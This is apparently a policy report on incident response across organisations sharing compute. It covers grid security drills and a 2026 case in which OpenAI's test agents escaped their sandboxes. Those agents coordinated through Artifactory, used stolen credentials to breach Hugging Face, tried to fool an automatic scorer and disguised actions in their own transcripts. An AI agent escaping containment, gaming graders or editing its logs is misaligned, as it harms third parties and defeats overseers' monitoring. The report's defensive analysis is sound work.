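Nobody was sure who should lead the response, because EGI CSIRT's job was to protect the grid's sites but the servers belonged to EGI's back office. The set-up there was ten years old and had passed through several administrators, and much of its documentation had been lost. EGI has since settled who is responsible. For AI providers, the equivalent mistake would be to run a coordinating centre's mail and records on one member's cloud. An intrusion at that member could then stop the centre from communicating when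 the other members most needed it.

### Cryptocurrency mining and altered logs

Gabriel also describes an undated case in which someone used the grid to mine cryptocurrency. An administrator at one site noticed an unusual load pattern and found signs of mining software in the program responsible. The jobs had come through the normal submission system with a personal certificate, so investigators could trace them all to one machine in France. They attributed about 100 core-years of computing to the mining, equivalent to 1,000 processor cores running for over a month.

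Timestamps on the disk showed that someone had planted several hacking tools on the French machine and altered its logs after the incident was reported, making the machine seem to be a victim itself. The logs recorded a login from a Chinese address, but the network's records showed no such connection, and the address had never been in use. Gabriel attributes the tampering to an insider who hoped to outwit the forensic team.

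The investigators caught the deception because they had a second set of records that the person controlling the machine could not edit. In a rented AI cluster, a developer's logs and a provider's network records could be checked against each other in the same way, if both parties keep them and are willing to hand them over.

### The 2020 supercomputer intrusions

In May 2020 intruders got into nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres in Switzerland, Germany and the UK, according to *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* reported that the Jülich research centre in Germany shut down three systems. Edinburgh took ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer, offline. EGI CSIRT concluded that the attacker was using stolen credentials to move from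 one victim to the next, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This was easy because researchers often had accounts on several machines. As of 20 May, EGI (2020) had no evidence of intrusions at its own federation's centres.

Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, recounts the response he led at the University of Bath. At 23:23 on Monday 11 May, the manager of Bath's computing cluster, who was on paternity leave, forwarded a warning about ARCHER under a subject line that didn't sound urgent. Colleagues formed a response team early the next afternoon. On Wednesday morning Davenport found that the mail system was marking the team's incident e-mails as spam. The team took the cluster offline at 15:27 that day, 40 hours after the first warning, and brought it back on 22 May. Staff later treated 3 May as the start of the attack, so the intruder may have had access for eight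 days before anyone at Bath received a warning.

Jülich's warning reached ARCHER through the computer maker Cray, whose German branch told its British branch, which told ARCHER. Within the UK, the regional computing centres kept information to themselves, and Davenport thinks that universities without links to them fared much worse than Bath. None of these institutions had sales to protect, whereas AI providers would. Many AI providers buy chips from Nvidia, which could relay warnings as Cray did, but only if each person in the chain thinks to pass the news on.

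Six years later, people outside classified circles still did not know what flaw the attackers had used. Bath restored its service without being sure it had fixed the flaw. The press attributed the attacks to cryptocurrency mining, but Davenport suspects the mining was camouflage.

### What happens in drills

The simplest drills test whether security contacts answer. In 2018 EGI CSIRT asked 272 contacts to click on a link, and 66% had done so within an hour, 79% within four hours and 86% within a day. Two took 39 days, and nine never clicked directly. In a similar test of eduGAIN, a network that links universities' login systems, 36 of 48 participants responded within five days, according to GÉANT, which runs it. A click shows only that someone reads the messages. The most demanding level on GÉANT's scale of drill depth tests whether a team can investigate and resolve an incident.

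In EGI's security service challenges, the organisers send specially built malware through an experiment's normal job system, and sites must find it, stop it and report what it did. The 2019 challenge used LHCb's system and involved 62 centres, 17 of them in the UK, according to Crooks's *SSC-19.03 Lessons Learned and Best Practices*. The organisers submitted the jobs on 11 March. One site reported unusual activity on 13 March, and another the next day. On Friday 15 March, the organisers made the malware more conspicuous by having it mine cryptocurrency and flood a Dutch institute with traffic. EGI CSIRT warned all sites at 15:15 that day.

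Within five minutes, sites began to suspend the account that appeared to have submitted the jobs. It was the shared identity that LHCb uses to start its pilot jobs, and about an hour later the sites realised they had cut off the whole experiment. EGI's current procedure recommends against suspending such an identity immediately unless there is an emergency or serious risk, or the experiment doesn't respond. The older *LCG/EGEE Incident Handling and Response Guide* (Neilson, 2005), a joint guide for the European grid, favoured blocking access first and restoring it piece by piece.

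An AI compute provider that saw an attack coming from a developer's account would face the same choice. Suspending the account would stop the attack but might also halt a training run on thousands of chips. If the developer gave each job or agent its own credentials, the provider could suspend one job or agent and leave the rest running.

Crooks scored British sites on how quickly they completed each task. For a site that finished a task, the formula was:

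score = 100 × target time ÷ actual time, up to a maximum of 100

A site that took eight hours on a task meant to take four would score 50. Sites averaged 94 for reporting, 94 for suspending the user's access to computing and 98 for stopping the malware, but only 48 for suspending access to storage, mainly because of a problem with one storage system. Crooks also gives a "mean" of 73 for reporting without explaining how it differs from the average. Forensics averaged 26, partly because many of the jobs had died over the weekend before sites could examine them.

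These scores slightly overstate the sites' performance, because response time was counted from the broadcast and only between 09:00 and 17:00 on working days. A site in the broadcast's own time zone that first replied at 11:00 on Monday would have counted as answering in under four hours, although nearly 68 hours had passed. Because the sites had been told what to look for, the scores also give little idea of how many would have found the malware unaided. Case reports can't fill that gap, because they cover only incidents that somebody noticed.

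*OSG-EGI Security drill* (Wartel, 2020) describes a joint drill in which the organiser split the clues between the two sides of the Atlantic. The same web address led to a suspicious script when opened from one side and to something harmless when opened from the other, so neither team could solve the case alone. Wartel extended the exercise from four hours to seven days, and the teams still failed. Detection at the British site took three days, and Fermilab in the US never noticed the suspicious download. EGI's team stopped using the agreed messaging channel after four minutes and took two days to ask its American colleagues what they had found.

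Wartel praised both teams' technical skills and blamed the lack of a common coordinator, since nobody did the tasks that everyone was responsible for. He also conceded that he had designed the drill badly, with misleading triggers and an unclear scope. The drill is therefore poor evidence of how often a real attack would go undetected. The teams' failure to compare notes is harder to blame on the design, since they had met beforehand to plan an exercise in doing that.

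The next large challenge, in March 2023, simulated an attack through the CMS experiment's systems. It involved 58 centres and 141 gateways, the machines through which jobs enter a site. Responders had to coordinate across EGI, OSG, eduGAIN and CMS. According to GridPP (2023), sites had four working hours each to give initial feedback, stop the malicious jobs and ban the certificate, and 24 hours to send a sample of the malware. Crooks and his co-organisers found no clear handover between EGI and OSG, and OSG's sites were not part of the central suspension system. Two people did all the coordinating, which Kouřil and Gabriel called "heavily understaffed" in *Simulation of a large-scale security incident*. They recommended that the organisations meet at least once a day during an incident.

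The 2023 challenge also exposed a delay in cutting off cloud users. When a university cancelled a fake user's identity, the user's virtual machines kept running until local teams stopped them, and the user's access tokens remained valid for some time. In the example of developer D, cancelling a stolen password at B would likewise not end any session that an agent had already opened at C.

### Pooled threat intelligence

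Research sites used to share signs of an attack, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, by e-mailing all security contacts. Crooks and colleagues noted in 2023 that this caused delays because the team sending the e-mails held back new details to avoid flooding its readers. The sites are moving to MISP, a platform where a team enters such details once and other sites' monitoring systems can fetch them automatically.

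*Deploying Security Operations Centre capabilities* (Crooks, Vâlsan and Atherton) describes two ways of using this information that were in progress by March 2026. Large sites copy and inspect their network traffic. CERN monitors its 400-gigabit-per-second internet connection and keeps detailed records of the commands run on its grid clusters. The British Tier-1 site monitors ten 100-gigabit-per-second links and misses from under 1% to a few per cent of the traffic.

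Smaller sites can use Unicor, a tool that compares a site's records of domain name look-ups with MISP's list of suspicious names and sends an alert when it finds a match. It can also search old records for newly listed names. An outside security team can support the local staff who receive the alerts. The British part of the grid had begun a pilot at Lancaster and planned to extend it to its larger Tier-2 sites.

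The Unicor design might suit rival AI providers, since each could search its own records without showing them to the others. But somebody has to identify a suspicious name or address first. If an AI agent used a stolen but valid password to reach an ordinary service, as in the example of B and C, there might be nothing to search for until B had investigated and published a name or address.

### Urgent patching in 2026

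In 2026 the grid site at Manchester had to deal with a Linux flaw that let any ordinary user take full control of a machine. Love recounts in *Addressing Critical Security Issues in Compute Systems* that he heard about it on a Thursday night. A grid security team had sent its own advisory, but when a colleague forwarded the original warning, the university's mail system bounced it as malware. Bath's filters had failed in much the same way six years earlier.

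The recommended fix required restarting every machine, so Manchester would have had to wait days for running jobs to finish or kill them, as some sites did. Love's team instead found and tested a way to block the vulnerable part of the running system, and protected all the compute nodes about two hours after starting to discuss the problem. Developers of large models would value such a method, because restarting machines during a training run wastes computing time.

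More flaws of the same kind followed on successive Thursdays. Love attributes the discoveries mainly to people using AI to search for flaws, and he expects many more. His team has since stopped the compute nodes from loading system components they don't need.

He found no sign in the site's central logs that anyone had exploited the first flaw, so the team did not rebuild the machines. Central logs are better evidence than logs on the machine itself, because an intruder with full control of the machine could alter those, as the insider did in the French case. But central logs cannot rule out an intrusion that left nothing for the logging system to record.

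## AI incidents that crossed company boundaries

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, but neither company knew then whose agents were responsible. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems, the two companies compared evidence they had gathered separately and realized the agents were OpenAI's.

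### The test and the early warnings

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI switched off safeguards that normally block such work so that it could measure its models' full ability, according to its technical report published on 26 August. OpenAI confined the agents to sandboxes, which are isolated test environments, without direct internet access. The agents could install software packages through a copy of JFrog's Artifactory program that OpenAI ran itself.

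OpenAI's tests include 198 tasks that no model has solved, some of which appear to be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other in Artifactory. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

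OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before then. On 13 May, during a training run, an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to search for a missing file. On 26 May, agents used six more credentials to write to Hugging Face and set up a relay there. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July break-in.

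The clearest warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. By then agents had administrator access to Artifactory, so the episode would probably have counted as a control incident under the US agencies' later definition.

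The agents' heavy use of Artifactory knocked it offline late on 4 July. The next day responders found that someone had taken it over, and on 6 July OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board by a different method.

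OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not grasp how significant the message board was in early July. The company already had an incident plan, monitoring tools and staff on call, but observations by one team in May and another in June did not lead to a decision to stop. A coordinating centre for several providers would face the same difficulty with less information, since it would see only what each company's staff chose to pass on.

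### The attack of 11–13 July

On 9 July the agents took over a sandbox that a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, had left open to anyone on the internet, and used it as a base. On 10 July they found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, they exploited a flaw in the way Hugging Face processes datasets and obtained confidential information from one of its production machines. By 16:07 they were running commands there. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters.

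The agents reached internal credentials and source code. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to the company's timeline as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). All five were apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, an earlier benchmark by the same group. The last action Hugging Face could recover took place at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, more than 57 hours after the first disclosure of confidential information.

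Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an automated system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, with connecting several signals that together pointed to an intrusion. The post, published on a Thursday, says Hugging Face detected the intrusion "earlier this week" but doesn't give the time of the first alert. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness.

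Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days, and the logs, which contained the stolen credentials, stayed inside the company.

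A joint response team for AI providers would need to settle in advance which models it would use to analyse evidence. It would be awkward if the team depended on a model from the developer whose agents it was investigating, or if that developer's safeguards blocked the model from processing the evidence. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams wider access to its models, but Hugging Face had already contained the attack.

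### How the companies found the connection

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company made the connection. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's own research systems. Agents in further ExploitGym tests were attacking those systems, but responders at first saw no link to Hugging Face. They began stopping the tests at 17:37.

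The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility for the attack through this routine request.

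Any of these details could have revealed the connection earlier if the companies had compared them on 17 July. The date when Hugging Face first found OpenAI's server name isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much time this would have saved. Research sites already share such details through the MISP platform. AI developers could agree that after any unexplained attack by AI agents, each would search its own records, including those of tests it believed were isolated, for the accounts and addresses the victim listed as suspicious.

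The first public accounts seemed to conflict about who detected the attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI's later report largely reconciles the two accounts. Its security team did detect an attack by itself on 19 July, but it was the one on OpenAI's own systems. According to Seetharaman, Satter and Cai, OpenAI has said that Reuters' reporting contained inaccuracies but has not specified them.

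Stopping the models took longer than identifying them. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July. On 25 July it ended training and use of the model itself and of models derived from it. On 29 July, nine days after making the connection, staff found another saved version from the same family that was still receiving some traffic. Stopping every copy of a model could be even harder for a developer with copies at three providers. A shared record of which model versions are running where would help responders check that they had stopped them all, but only if the developer kept it accurate.

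### Who held the other records

Besides OpenAI and Hugging Face, several infrastructure companies probably had useful evidence. The third column of the table is an inference from each company's role.

| Company | Part in the incident | Records it would normally hold | Known part in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | Hosted the customer sandbox that agents used as a base | The customer's identity and activity on its machines | Confirmed the episode publicly on 28 July |
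| Organization 1 | Hosted an account where agents stored credentials and files | Logins, uploads and downloads | OpenAI arranged to preserve and remove the files; no date given for notifying the company |
| JFrog | Made the Artifactory software | Details of the software and its flaws, but probably not OpenAI's usage logs | Received OpenAI's first report on 6 July; later helped to reproduce the flaws and test fixes |
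| Cloud companies used by OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hosted affected systems | Account activity and some network traffic | No role described in OpenAI's report |

OpenAI does not say whether any of these companies supplied logs. While trying to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' records from the Modal customer's sandbox. It used them, along with its own platform logs, to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. This depended on the agents having left records where Hugging Face could reach them. A standing agreement with cloud companies would let a victim ask for such evidence and would settle who may collect it from a machine belonging to another company's customer.

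Modal's role also shows how little a compute provider may notice. Its chief technology officer said that the agents had not compromised Modal's platform (Nolan, 2026, *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*). The customer had published an interface that let anyone run code without logging in, so the agents' first use of it could have looked to Modal like any other visitor's. Later activity, such as connecting the sandbox to Hugging Face's private network, might have been easier to recognise as suspicious, if Modal's monitoring covered it.

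Modal could identify its customer. The exposed application was connected with CyberGym, but a researcher on that project told Bloomberg he did not know who had set the application up, according to Claims Journal (2026). When an incident happens on rented machines, the provider may be the only party that can tell investigators whom to contact.

The large cloud companies are more relevant to shared training compute, but much less is known about them. OpenAI said in its conference talk on the incident, in a passage quoted by Willison, that agents had obtained credentials connected with Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing secrets. Microsoft may therefore have had records of some of the activity, though it is unclear from the talk whether Microsoft's monitoring flagged anything or whether OpenAI asked for Microsoft's logs.

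On 28 July OpenAI acknowledged that agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners but gave no names or dates. Reuters revealed Modal's involvement to the public that same day, 19 days after the agents first ran code there, though Modal may well have known earlier.

### What the independent review covered

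Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. Because the material was so long, they relied heavily on AI agents to read it. After the reviewers reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set.

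The review is much stronger evidence about the agents than about OpenAI's response. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation. The reviewers therefore did not check when OpenAI received its alerts, who decided to continue the test in June or how quickly the company informed others. Hugging Face's dates support parts of the account, but nobody independent has published a check of OpenAI's internal timeline.

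OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review. The reviewers say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They knew that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future, and admit that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction. A coordinating centre that companies could leave at will would face similar pressure.

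The transcripts revealed the agents' purpose, which the victim's logs could not. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A compute provider investigating an attack by a tenant's agents would likewise need the developer's records to establish the agents' purpose.

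Those records can also be unreliable. Some agents researched how to alter their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated contained actions the agents had successfully disguised, all on a small scale. OpenAI found no case where such attempts affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. A provider's separate host and network records would still help investigators check the transcripts, as network records revealed the altered logs in the French cryptocurrency case.

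### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a concerning finding. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

The last rule reverses the default from June, when the on-call staff let the test continue even though they had confirmed what the agents were doing. Now even an unresolved alert should lead to a pause. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

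OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that analysing agents' logs was a basic part of monitoring and that he had asked OpenAI to release redacted records of the attack.

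The published rules are less specific about other companies. OpenAI plans to decide who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but gives no deadline. In the earlier example, developer D could follow the same rules and pause its agents at provider B within the hour, while C kept accepting a password the agents had already stolen.

IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* observed that policymakers depended on voluntary disclosure for information, and suggested that Congress ask which company had detected the breach first and what OpenAI's rules required. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing, partly because OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity as it happened. OpenAI's August report gives the timing of detection but does not establish whether staff followed the existing incident plan in June.

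### A Medicare portal and a shared test contractor

Another AI incident involved a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The access took place on 18 June, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Part of that delay may have come before anyone noticed the access, so the dates do not show how long anyone withheld the news.

Joint oversight would need to fix different problems depending on whether a developer is slow to discover an incident or slow to tell the victim. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI contacted the victim within about a day of the alert on 19 July, so most of the delay came from failing to detect or recognise the attack. A notification deadline that started at discovery would have made little difference. If a developer knows about an incident for weeks before telling the victim, better monitoring would not help, but a deadline could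 help a great deal.

Incidents can also involve a company hired to test models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said incidents involving the evaluation contractor Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

If rival developers use the same contractor, one badly isolated test environment could let several companies' agents reach the internet. The contractor might be the first to see that the failures had a common cause, but confidentiality terms could prevent it from warning one client about another's incident. Developers could allow the contractor to describe the technical fault to other clients without naming the affected client or revealing anything about its model. They would also need to agree in advance whether the contractor or the developer must notify an outside victim, since each might otherwise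 assume the other had done so.

### Detection and notification times

The times below run from the first known access in each episode. A dash marks a missing figure. The table includes the Artifactory takeover, which began inside OpenAI, because an outside company had to fix the software.

| Event | First detector | Time to attribution | Time to notification | Parties informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
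| Medicare portal, 18 June | – | – | 84 days | US government |
| Artifactory takeover, 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | About 1 day | 10 days | JFrog |
| Modal customer's sandbox, 9 July | – | – | – | OpenAI said it was notifying service owners |
| Account at Organization 1, 9 July | OpenAI | About 11 days | – | OpenAI said it was notifying service owners |
| Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face | 9 days | 9 days for OpenAI to tell Hugging Face | Law enforcement and the public by 16 July, through Hugging Face; the public again on 21 July, through OpenAI |

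These figures cannot support an average response time for the industry. Three of the five rows come from a single chain of events in July, and the Artifactory takeover was an earlier stage of the same tests. The response time also depends on which event it is measured from. OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the first breach at Hugging Face, twelve days after the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, and about one day after the alert on 19 July.

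The sample leaves out incidents that nobody noticed and those that companies kept private. Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, so OpenAI had no opportunity to keep the break-in quiet. Had Hugging Face missed the intrusion, OpenAI might still have discovered it through the stolen credentials, but the public might not have heard about it. There is also no count of similar tests that ended without trouble, which is needed to estimate how often agents break out.

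Compute providers may be able to detect such behaviour even though the table lists none as a first detector. The cloud companies may have had no duty to look, or may have raised alerts that nobody published. Finding out would require their logs from the days of the attack, or a controlled test in which providers tried to spot misbehaving agents without the developer's help.

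## Compute pooled voluntarily

WLCG's sites promise fixed amounts of compute in advance, and a Tier-1 centre must give a year's notice to leave. Other pools require much less commitment. Cloud companies donate machine time to public research programmes, members of the public let scientists run jobs on their home computers, and groups of strangers train language models together over the internet. These pools differ in who contributes, who chooses the jobs, who can stop a job and who is responsible for any harm it causes.

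### Public pools in the United States and Europe

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives US researchers and teachers access to computers, data and AI models supplied by companies and government agencies. It began as a pilot in 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF), which counts over 800 research projects and more than 25 private-sector partners since then. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a post on a grants website, gives a figure of about 900, which includes educators as well as research teams. An earlier OECD entry listed 13 other federal agencies as partners. These figures measure the pool's reach but not how many chips it has, so they can't be used to compare it with a company's training cluster.

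Universities, non-profits, public agencies and small businesses with federal grants can apply to the NAIRR Pilot. According to the pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each resource may have its own eligibility rules and NAIRR assigns proposals accordingly, so suppliers keep some control. According to Granted AI, projects should finish within 12 months, and the pilot publishes each one's title, abstract and lead researcher. The researcher sends short updates after one month and six months and a three-page report at the end. The pilot also collects data on how participants use the resources. The public can therefore see each project's aims, but the fullest account arrives after the team has used the compute.

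Bruch (2026) announced in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run a permanent operations centre for NAIRR with its counterpart in Texas. NSF expects the centre to coordinate the suppliers, run the application portal and train users. NSF's announcement does not assign responsibility for harm that a project causes, so responsibility presumably still depends on the supplier's terms, the researcher's institution and ordinary law.

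The EU and participating countries fund supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which offers companies time on them through its "AI factories". EuroHPC measures allocations in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one graphics processor used for one hour. Its *AI Factories Access Calls* lists three ways for companies to apply.

| Access mode | Intended users | Size | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
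| Playground | Small firms, start-ups and beginners | Limited | First come, first served, within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms and start-ups with some experience | Up to 50,000 GPU hours | Continuous, with approval within 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Developers of large models and applications | Over 50,000 GPU hours, for at most a year | Two cut-off dates a month |

The Fast Lane figures come from LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. A separate track for science and EU research projects had six cut-off dates in 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025).

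A hundred chips would take three weeks to use 50,000 GPU hours. Colossus 2 could do about as much work in two minutes. Fast reviews are therefore less worrying here than they would be at a frontier developer's scale. Playground reviewers check whether the applicant is eligible and whether the project suits the machine, according to EuroHPC JU. Judging whether a training run might produce a dangerous model would take more than two days and require different expertise.

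### Volunteer computing and duplicate work

In volunteer computing, a project sends small pieces of work to computers it doesn't control. Some volunteers have faulty machines, and a few cheat to climb the public rankings of contributors. Many projects use BOINC, software from the University of California, Berkeley, which checks for wrong results mainly by repeating work. The server sends the same job to two volunteers and compares their answers. If the answers agree, it accepts the result and credits both volunteers. If they differ, it sends out more copies until enough answers match.

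Different processors round numbers slightly differently, so a project may tolerate small discrepancies or send both copies of a task to similar machines. It can also save effort by checking a machine less often once it has a long record of correct answers.

If 1% of machines make random errors, both copies of a job will go wrong about once in 10,000 times, and the server will accept a wrong answer only if the two match. Collusion is harder to catch. If one person secretly controls 10% of the machines and the server assigns jobs at random, both copies will go to that person's machines 1% of the time. A third copy cuts this to 0.1%, but the project then gets only a third of the useful work its volunteers' machines could do.

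Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, relies less on duplicates. It normally assigns each piece of work to one machine and reissues it if that machine reports an error or misses the deadline. At its peak the project reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A hundred days at that rate would supply about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the number used to train GPT-4. But protein simulations divide into pieces that need little contact with one another, while machines training one model must keep exchanging results.

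Running the same job on two machines and comparing the results shows that the machines did the job they received, but not whether the job was a good idea, since the results of a harmful calculation would match too. Volunteers rely on the project's scientists to judge that and can withdraw their machines if they lose confidence.

### Training over the internet on contributed chips

In a data centre, chips usually exchange results after every training step. Home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 at typical home upload speeds would take 5,000 years. Developers therefore have each participant train for many steps before sharing results, and compress what it shares. Some also split the model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, so that each participant holds only one.

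The table shows the main recent runs. The estimates of total compute use a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors only |
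| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 over the run, up to 20 at a time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributed machines |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 chips that the developer obtained from several providers |

Covenant-72B used the most compute. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Covenant-72B* as the largest run of its kind. Covenant AI, the company behind it, let anyone with suitable hardware join. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024.

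Participants needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips each. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the cost of renting eight at about $50 an hour and argues that this excludes almost everyone. Cruz leads a competing project, but the point about cost is fair. Twenty participants with the minimum hardware would have 160 chips in total.

Orion-100B has more parameters but ran for only about two days, as a demonstration. Its 48 chips came from several providers and sat in five US data centres, with each copy of the model split into 16 stages. It is a small example of one developer training one model on several providers' hardware at once. Public evidence does not establish that Anthropic or OpenAI have trained their models this way. Excluding synchronisation time, Orion-100B trained at about 65% of the speed Cruz would expect from chips in one place. Cruz describes the providers only as sources of chips,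 with no part in overseeing the run.

All these runs used far less compute than frontier training. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B falls within its estimated range for those runs. The compute used in such runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that internet projects can gather enough chips to do so this decade.

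### Checking the contributions

Covenant-72B replaced duplicate work with a test of whether each contribution improved the model. Repeating every participant's training would have halved the useful compute, and small rounding differences between chips would have made the copies hard to compare. A round worked like this:

1. Each participant trained for 30 steps on text assigned to it, which took about 20 minutes, and uploaded a compressed record of how its copy of the model had changed.
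2. A validator, a participant with the job of scoring the others, made quick checks on every upload, for example whether it started from the current version of the model.
3. The validator applied some of the uploads to the model and measured how much each reduced the model's errors on small samples of text.
4. It compared the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. If the other text improved more, the participant received a negative score, because it had probably copied someone else's work or skipped its own.
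5. Using scores built up over many rounds, the validator chose up to 20 contributions, and every participant added the same ones to its copy.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted work each round and 16.9 had it accepted. The project also scaled each contribution so that one abnormally large change couldn't dominate the result. These checks protect against machines that skip work or malfunction. But a contribution that improved the model's predictions while adding a backdoor would probably pass, since the validator measures only the improvement.

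Pluralis Research, which ran Pluralis-8B, put more of its effort into controlling who could join. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), its admission service, the Authorizer, could check a machine's memory and connection, confirm that it was running unmodified software and require its owner to log in. An admitted machine received a signed credential that other machines could verify without asking Pluralis. The credential soon expired, so Pluralis could remove a machine by refusing to renew its credential. Short-lived credentials limit a weakness seen in the 2023 grid drill, where a cancelled user's access tokens kept working for some time.

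Pluralis had no direct way to inspect a machine once it had joined. It relied on each machine's self-reported measurements and on a shared directory where machines registered their presence. A separate monitor compared the directory with the admission records and could raise an alert if it found an unauthorised machine. A developer that rents a cluster is better placed to inspect the machines because it controls its own software on them.

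Letting anyone join a training run can cause it to fail. Cruz's team invited anyone to help train a 15-billion-parameter model in June 2025, and the system collapsed almost immediately under overload and deliberate attacks. The team then spent months testing smaller models. It plans to open its 100-billion-parameter project to participants but has not yet done so.

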